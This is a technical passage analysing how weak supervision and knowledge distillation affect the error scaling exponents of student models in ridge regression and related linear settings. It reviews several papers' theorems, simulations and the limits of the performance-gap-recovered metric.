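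Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the decaying step size. A common alternative is to keep the step size constant and average the weights over the whole run. The early weights then lower the average, so it underestimates the first coefficient by a fraction of about 1/T. Ridge regression underestimates it by a fraction of the same order, so saturation returns with averaging.

As a result, a student trained with early stopping can have a better exponent than even a perfectly tuned ridge supervisor, which the two-stage ridge analysis does not show. For example, with α = 2, r = 2, noise variance 1 and a million true labels, the best ridge regression has an error of about 0.000021 and an exponent of 0.80. A ridge supervisor with the fixed penalty λ = 1, which is far too small, has an error of about 0.0008. If a student learns from unlimited labels by this second supervisor and stops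 at the right time, its error is about 0.000005 and its exponent is 0.89. This exponent is still no better than the same student would have with the million true labels.

The perfectly tuned ridge regression would be a worse supervisor for this student, because it slightly underestimates the leading coefficients and the student reproduces these underestimates. The student's error is then about 0.000009, less than half its supervisor's, but the student's scaling exponent stays at 0.80.

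### When the supervisor has better features

Wendao Wu and colleagues also allow the two models to have different features, and they identify one mechanism for strong supervisors and another for weak ones. The first, which they call "spectral horizon expansion", applies to knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

In this setting the variances of the student's features decay faster than those of the supervisor's (α_s is larger than α_t), so the student learns fewer directions than the supervisor in a single pass. Suppose α_t = 2, α_s = 3 and the signal energy in direction k is k^(−2). From n_t true labels, the supervisor learns about n_t^(1/2) directions and the student about n_t^(1/3), and their errors fall with exponents 1/2 and 1/3. If the student instead learns from unlimited labels produced by the supervisor, its error also falls with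 exponent 1/2 (Theorem 3). With a million true labels, the student's error is then about 10 times smaller than if it had trained on the true labels itself, ignoring constants.

The exponent changes here, but the baseline is not quite A. The true-label student has only n_t inputs, while the distilled student has an unlimited supply. The true-label student is also held back by training in a single pass. A ridge regression on the student's own features, with a small enough penalty, would reach exponent 1/2 from the same n_t true labels. The supervisor therefore compensates for a limit of the training method.

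If the student simply lacks some of the supervisor's features, the paper proves only that distillation beats training on n_t true labels (Theorem 2). The part of the target that the student cannot represent acts like extra label noise. With unlimited supervisor labels, this noise averages out, which lowers the constant.

The opposite mismatch is more harmful. If the supervisor lacks features that the student has and the target depends on, the student never learns that part of the target, however many labels it receives (Lemma 2). The student's error then levels off, so its scaling exponent eventually drops to zero.

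In the simulations, both models had 100 directions, with α_t = 1 and usually α_s = 1.5. The supervisor learned from 2,000 true labels and then labelled 500,000 inputs for the student. The student's error came close to the supervisor's and was lower than the error of a student trained on the true labels. This advantage grew with the number of true labels and with the difference between the spectra, as the theory predicts, but the team did not fit exponents.

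### When the supervisor has learned too much noise

The mechanism for weak supervisors is "spectral denoising", and it is essentially the one already found in ridge regression. Both models can represent the target, whose signal lies entirely in the first m directions. The supervisor uses a fixed initial step size and therefore learns about n_t^(1/α_t) directions, most of which contain only noise. The student stops before it has learned much of that noise. Theorem 5 gives these exponents:

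- supervisor: 1 − 1/α_t
- student: 1 − 1/(α_t (2α_s + 1))

With α = 2 for both models, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a change against the supervisor (B). But the supervisor is again badly tuned. According to the paper's error bound, a supervisor whose step size shrinks roughly like 1/n_t would have exponent 1, because it would learn only approximately m directions.

The student's exponent of 0.9 is probably too low. The proof bounds the noise that the student picks up in the late directions by using the largest share it learns of any late direction for all of them. But this share falls quickly with k. Adding up the noise direction by direction gives a total of about m/n_t, up to logarithms, so a well-stopped student should also reach exponent 1.

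The theorem's formula for the best stopping time is less reliable. The proof finds the best number of directions and then treats the student's sample size as proportional to that number, but the number of directions learned grows only as the sample size to the power 1/α_s.

Wendao Wu and colleagues also conclude that the performance gap recovered tends to 100% as the supervisor's data grow. In their proof, they compute the unrecovered share by dividing the student's error by the supervisor's, which treats the true-label student's error as zero. If the two models have the same features and step size, the true-label student with n_t labels is another copy of the supervisor, so there is no gap to recover.

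Even when the gap is well defined, the fraction recovered is a poor guide to exponents. It tends to 100% whenever the weakly supervised student's error falls faster than the supervisor's, whether or not its exponent matches that of the true-label student. Suppose the supervisor, the weakly supervised student and the true-label student have errors n^(−0.5), n^(−0.9) and n^(−1), where n is the number of labels. At a million labels, the weakly supervised student has recovered 99.7% of the gap, but its error is four times that of the true-label student, and this ratio keeps growing with n.

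In simulations, the student's error was lowest partway through training, so stopping time mattered. The supervisor learned from 2,000 noisy labels, and the signal occupied between 1 and 50 of 100 directions. Stopping at the point of lowest error mattered most when the signal occupied few directions.

### A heavier penalty without a power law

Moniri and Hassani analyze heavier student penalties in a model where the number of features grows in proportion to both sample sizes. The errors then approach fixed limits instead of falling to zero, so there is no scaling exponent for weak supervision to change.

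Their features also all have the same variance. In that case, if the number of features d stays fixed while n_t grows, a heavier penalty leaves the exponent at 1. An unpenalised supervisor estimates each coefficient with variance of about τ²/n_t, so its error is about τ²d/n_t. When the total signal energy is 1, the best uniform shrinkage divides this error by 1 + τ²d/n_t, which approaches 1 as n_t grows. With τ² = 1, shrinkage reduces the error by about a tenth when the supervisor has ten labels per feature and by about a hundredth when it has a hundred. To improve the exponent, the penalty has to suppress many noisy directions while leaving the important ones alone, which requires the directions to have different variances.

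### Noise in shared and separate directions

The supervisor's noise can also shrink because the student has different features from the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies two pretrained models whose useful features span d_t and d_s directions, with an overlap of d_o. In the paper's example, one model might identify a car's brand from the logo, which takes few features, and the other from the overall design, which takes many.

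If both models can represent the target well, noise dominates their errors. The supervisor's error is then proportional to d_t/n_t, and the student's to

d_o/n_t + (d_s/n_s) × (d_t − d_o)/n_t

The student inherits the supervisor's noise in the shared directions. Noise in the other directions acts like independent label noise, and only a fraction d_s/n_s of it remains in the student's error. With d_t = 100, d_s = 10, d_o = 5 and n_s = 10,000, the student's error is about a twentieth of the supervisor's.

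Whether this reduction changes the exponent depends on how the dimensions grow. If they are fixed, the shared noise limits the gain to the factor d_o/d_t, which changes only the constant. If both models can represent the target exactly, the student's error cannot fall faster than 1/n_t, because the target lies in both feature spaces and d_o is therefore at least 1. With no overlap, the error could fall faster if n_s grew with n_t.

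The exponent improves if the supervisor's dimension grows with its data and the overlap grows more slowly, provided that n_s also grows faster than d_s. Suppose that d_t = n_t^0.6, both d_s and d_o are n_t^(1/3), and n_s = n_t. The supervisor then has exponent 0.4 and the student 2/3. The ridge example with an under-regularised supervisor has the same exponents, because replacing d_t with K_t and both d_s and d_o with K_s almost exactly reproduces the noise formula for very wide ridge models. This improvement is relative to the supervisor (B). The same student trained directly on the n_t true labels has error proportional to d_s/n_t, so its exponent is also 2/3 in this example.

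### Trained networks

Most experiments with neural networks have tested whether the student outperforms its supervisor at a single sample size. Burns and colleagues measured the performance gap recovered by GPT-4-family students for supervisors of different sizes, but this does not give a scaling exponent. Moniri and Hassani note that the gains in those experiments were larger when the student could update its features than when it trained only a final linear layer, so a theory with fixed features may miss part of the effect.

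Ildiz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 images with labels from three much smaller supervisors, which had 28,286, 58,342 and 127,094 parameters. The students were more accurate than their supervisors (B) but less accurate than the same network trained on true labels (A). This experiment does not test the scaling theorem, which is about how the error changes with the student's sample size.

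Wendao Wu and colleagues found that three networks estimated people's ages with lower error when trained on a strong supervisor's estimates than when trained on the true ages. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 20,000 photographs, used it to label the same number of training photographs for the three smaller networks, and trained only the last layer of each. The gain was larger for networks whose feature variances decayed faster, which agrees with the theory of horizon expansion. But they tested each network at only one sample size, so the results cannot show whether the supervisor's labels improved the exponent or only the constant.

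A fitted scaling law comes closer to the question. Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, model the loss of a language-model student with N parameters, trained on D tokens of text with a supervisor whose own loss is L_T. In simplified notation, their formula is

student loss = L_T + F × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c

The factor F depends on L_T and on how L_T compares with the loss the student would reach without a supervisor. For a given supervisor, F settles to a constant as the student and its data grow. The exponents a, b and c are the same for all supervisors.

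The formula therefore assumes that a different supervisor changes the floor and the constant but not the eventual exponents. A good fit is compatible with that assumption, but testing it would require comparing this formula with one whose exponents depend on the supervisor. The second term is also always positive, so the formula can't describe a student that beats its supervisor, which makes it better suited to ordinary distillation than to weak-to-strong generalization.

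### Why a changed exponent is hard to measure

An error floor can easily be mistaken for a worse exponent. Suppose that a true-label student's error is n^(−0.5) and a weakly supervised student's is n^(−0.5) + 0.01, so weak labels have added a floor without changing the exponent. If the second student is measured at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 inputs, all five errors lie within 3% of a straight line with exponent 0.34 on logarithmic axes. Someone could wrongly conclude from this fit that weak supervision had reduced the exponent from 0.5 to 0.34. Extending the line to a million inputs gives an error of 0.004, while the actual error is 0.011.

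Such a floor should appear when student inputs are added but the supervisor stays fixed, because the student cannot filter out all of the supervisor's mistakes. Measuring the exponent in the number of true labels requires retraining the supervisor at every size. Estimating the floor as part of the fit helps only if some measurements are close enough to it. Otherwise, a higher floor with a steeper slope fits about as well as a lower floor with a shallower one.

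Short ranges also make small differences between exponents hard to detect. Hestness and colleagues measured small exponents for neural networks, so a difference of 0.03 would be substantial. Over the 16-fold range in the example, that difference changes the ratio between two students' errors by only 9%, compared with 51% over a millionfold range. If each of the five measurements has a random error of 5%, the difference between two fitted exponents has a standard error of about 0.03.

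For a more sensitive test, the experimenter can train the weakly supervised and true-label students on the same inputs and plot the ratio of their errors. On logarithmic axes, the slope of this ratio is the difference between the exponents, and some of the random variation cancels. The experimenter would also have to retune the stopping time at each size, because keeping the one tuned at the smallest size would itself change the exponent, just as a fixed ridge penalty does.

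## How much can the student gain at most?

When error is measured as a function of the number of true labels, a student can improve the exponent only by as much as its supervisor's training fell short of optimal. When both models are ridge regressions, the best student and the best supervisor have the same exponent, 2αR/(1 + 2αR). No procedure that starts from the same n_t noisy labels can guarantee an exponent above 2αr/(1 + 2αr) for every target in the class.

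### The limit set by the true labels

The student's only information about the target comes from its supervisor, which was trained on n_t noisy labels. Training the supervisor, labelling fresh inputs and training the student together make up a single procedure that turns n_t labelled examples into weights. The minimax bound restated by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues covers every such procedure. Fresh inputs and random features don't avoid the bound, because they contain no information about the target. Since squared error is convex, averaging the student over these random draws cannot increase its expected error.

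A variant of the running example (α = 2, r = 1/2, noise variance 1) shows where the bound comes from. Suppose a coin toss decides the sign of the target's coefficient in each direction, and the designer of the student knows everything else. With 1,000 labels, the data determine the signal in each direction only to within a variance of about 1/1,000. Beyond the tenth direction, the signal energy k^(−3) is smaller than that, so any guess at the sign is unreliable. Even the best possible estimate leaves at least 45% of the energy there as error, or about 0.002. A well-tuned ridge regression has an error of 0.012. With a million labels, the two errors are 0.00002 and 0.00013. In this example, a better method could therefore lower the error by a factor of about six at most, and could not make it fall faster as labels are added.

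Training a second student on the first one's predictions, and a third on the second's, doesn't help either, because the whole chain still starts from n_t labels.

This limit doesn't apply to the ideal supervisor of Ildiz and colleagues, because labels built from the true weights contain information that no finite number of noisy labels provides. A worst-case bound also doesn't limit how low the error can be on one known target. A method that always output the right weights for that target would have no error on it, but would fail on the others.

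A pretrained student can also exceed the limit if it learned something about the task in pretraining, because it then has information that didn't come from the labels. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a Chinese speaker who learns the names of Chinese colleagues from someone who doesn't speak the language, and pronounces them better than the teacher.

### Why the best student only ties

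Wu and colleagues optimise the settings of both models together and find that the best student's exponent equals the best supervisor's. In very wide models, the exponents match because two ridge filters in sequence are at least as strict as the stricter one alone. Let K be the smaller of K_s and K_t. The student then misses signal of at least order K^(−2αR) and keeps noise of at least order K/n_t. A single ridge regression on the true labels has the same trade-off, so the best K is again n_t^(1/(1 + 2αR)).

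Either model can do the filtering. The supervisor can fit the right number of directions while the student copies it, or the supervisor can fit too many while the student discards the excess. If both models filter well, the exponent does not improve further.

For r up to 1, the tie is at the minimax exponent, so no other kind of student could do better across the class. On smoother targets, an early-stopped student can achieve a better exponent than every ridge supervisor, but an early-stopped supervisor would match it. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues show that gradient descent with a suitable stopping time reaches the minimax exponent for every α above 1 and every r. They also prove that, on any well-specified linear regression problem, its error is at most a constant times that of ridge regression with comparable regularisation. Adding a student therefore doesn't improve the exponent for someone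 who has the true labels and can choose how to train on them.

### Four limits

True labels are one of four resources that can limit the student. Each row of the table covers the case where one resource grows and the other three are unlimited.

| Resource | Highest exponent for the student | Value for α = 2, r = 1/2 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's inputs, n_s | 2αR | 2 | Fixed features; any labels |
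| Student's width, p_s | 2α × min(r, 1/2) | 2 | Random features; any labels |
| True labels, n_t | 2αr/(1 + 2αr) for any method, 2αR/(1 + 2αR) for two ridge regressions | 2/3 | Fixed label noise; no other information about the target |
| Supervisor's width, p_t | 2αR, and at most twice the supervisor's own exponent | 2 | Noiseless supervisor; student starts from zero weights |

The limit for the student's inputs comes from the span argument. The limit for its width arises similarly, because a student can only combine the features it has. This limit stops rising at r = 1/2 instead of r = 1, because a random feature's component along direction k shrinks only as k^(−α/2), while the vectors in the span argument shrink as k^(−α). True labels have the lowest exponent in the example because they are the only resource affected by noise. If they were noiseless, the ridge limit in n_t would be 2αR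 as well.

When the supervisor's labels are wrong only because it has too few features, its width matters. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, if the total signal energy is 1, the student's error in this case is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. For power laws, Oliveira and Paquette give a stricter lower bound, which rules out any improvement in the exponent when r is at most 1/2 and allows a doubling only when r is at least 1.

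The bound of Medvedev and colleagues also shows that a student trained by a nearly useless supervisor of this kind must still have a large error. If the supervisor's error is 90% of the signal energy, the student's is at least 65%. Using a chain of students doesn't remove the limit, since every student's error is at least a quarter of the square of the original supervisor's.

The proof of these bounds requires that the supervisor could not become more accurate by scaling down all its predictions. The bounds therefore apply to supervisors that are too small, but not to those that have fitted too much noise. In the running example, about half the variance of the unpenalised supervisor's predictions is noise, and multiplying them by 0.55 would cut its error almost in half. The bounds don't cover this case, so they don't conflict with the student reaching an error of 0.00028 when the supervisor's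 was 1.0 out of a possible 1.2.

### What a gain is worth in data

If a method multiplies the error by a factor f without changing the exponent g, it has the same effect at every scale as using f^(−1/g) times as much data. The best supervisor's factor of 0.62 at exponent 0.5 is therefore equivalent to the 2.6 times as much data given earlier.

When a student has a better scaling exponent than its supervisor, its advantage grows with the number of true labels. Suppose the supervisor's exponent is 0.4, the student's is 2/3, and their constants are equal. To match a student whose labels derive from n true ones, the supervisor would need n^(5/3) true labels. That is about 4.6 million for n = 10,000, or 464 times as many, and 10 billion for n = 1,000,000, or 10,000 times as many.

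With the running example's constants, the gain is somewhat smaller. At 10,000 true labels, the supervisor with z_t = 0.6 has an error of 0.020, and a well-tuned student has an error of 0.0028. The supervisor would need about 1.3 million true labels to match the student if its penalty kept shrinking in the same way.

With a well-chosen penalty, though, the supervisor would reach the same error with about the original 10,000 labels. If the supervisor is already well tuned, adding a ridge student with the same number of inputs and the same penalty raises the error by about 29%, as much as discarding a third of the true labels would.

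### What the performance gap recovered can show

Write E_t for the supervisor's error, E_s for the student's and E_A for the true-label student's. Then

performance gap recovered = (E_t − E_s) / (E_t − E_A)

As n grows, this value tends to 1 if the student has the same exponent as the true-label student and a better one than the supervisor. If all three exponents are equal, the powers of n cancel and the value stays at a constant set by the three constant factors.

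The table gives an invented example of each. In the middle column, the supervisor's error is n^(−0.4), the student's is 2n^(−2/3), and the true-label student's is n^(−2/3). In the last column, the errors are 10n^(−0.4), 1.9n^(−0.4) and n^(−0.4), in the same order.

| True labels, n | Gap recovered, student has a better exponent than its supervisor | Gap recovered, all exponents equal |
|---|---|---|
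| 100 | 59% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 90% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 90% |

An experiment at 10,000 labels would give nearly the same value in both cases, so that result alone could not show whether the student's advantage over its supervisor would grow. At 100 labels, the student with the better exponent even has the lower score.

Measurements at several sizes are more informative, but the fraction of the gap recovered flattens out near 1, as Medvedev and colleagues point out about their own results. In one of their models, the student's error is at most about the supervisor's error to the power 1.49, and in another it is about the supervisor's error squared. The fraction recovered tends to 1 in both. Ignoring constants and logarithms, when the supervisor's error is 0.0001, the two students' errors are about 0.000001 and 0.00000001. The second error is a hundred times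 smaller, but both students have recovered about 99% of the gap or more.

As the earlier example with exponents 0.5, 0.9 and 1 showed, the gap recovered can also rise while the student's error grows relative to the true-label student's. In ridge regression, this happens when the number of student inputs, n_s, grows faster than the teacher's n_t true labels, because the true-label student benefits from every extra input while the weakly supervised student is still limited by n_t. In the running example with z_t = 0.6, suppose n_s = n_t^1.5 and the true-label student uses the best penalty for its n_s true labels. As n_t goes from 10,000 to a million, the gap recovered rises from 87% to 96%, but the weakly supervised student's error goes from 22 to 100 times the true-label student's.

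And if a well-tuned supervisor has as many true labels as the student has inputs, there is no gap to recover. Reporting the three errors separately avoids all these problems.

### How many inputs the full gain requires

In very wide models, the student needs about as many inputs as its supervisor has fitted directions, K_t, to reach the best exponent. The next table uses Wu and colleagues' formula to show how much worse the student does with fewer inputs. The supervisor again has z_t = 0.6 and a million true labels, so K_t is about 4,000 and the error is 0.0031. The student uses the best penalty for each sample size.

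| Student's inputs | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000 | 0.00033 |
| 4,000 | 0.00019 |
| 16,000 | 0.00014 |
| Unlimited | 0.00013 |

The student's error is about 45% above the lowest it could reach with 4,000 inputs, and about 10% above with 16,000. These gaps affect only the constant, as long as n_s grows in proportion to K_t.

A well-tuned supervisor needs to label far fewer inputs. With a million true labels, it fits only about 100 directions, and a ridgeless student with 300 inputs has an error of about 0.00014, compared with the supervisor's 0.00013. The number of inputs needed grows as n_t to the power 1/(1 + 2αR), so harder targets require more. For α = 2 and r = 0.1, a million true labels call for on the order of 19,000 inputs, and the student still only matches the supervisor's exponent.
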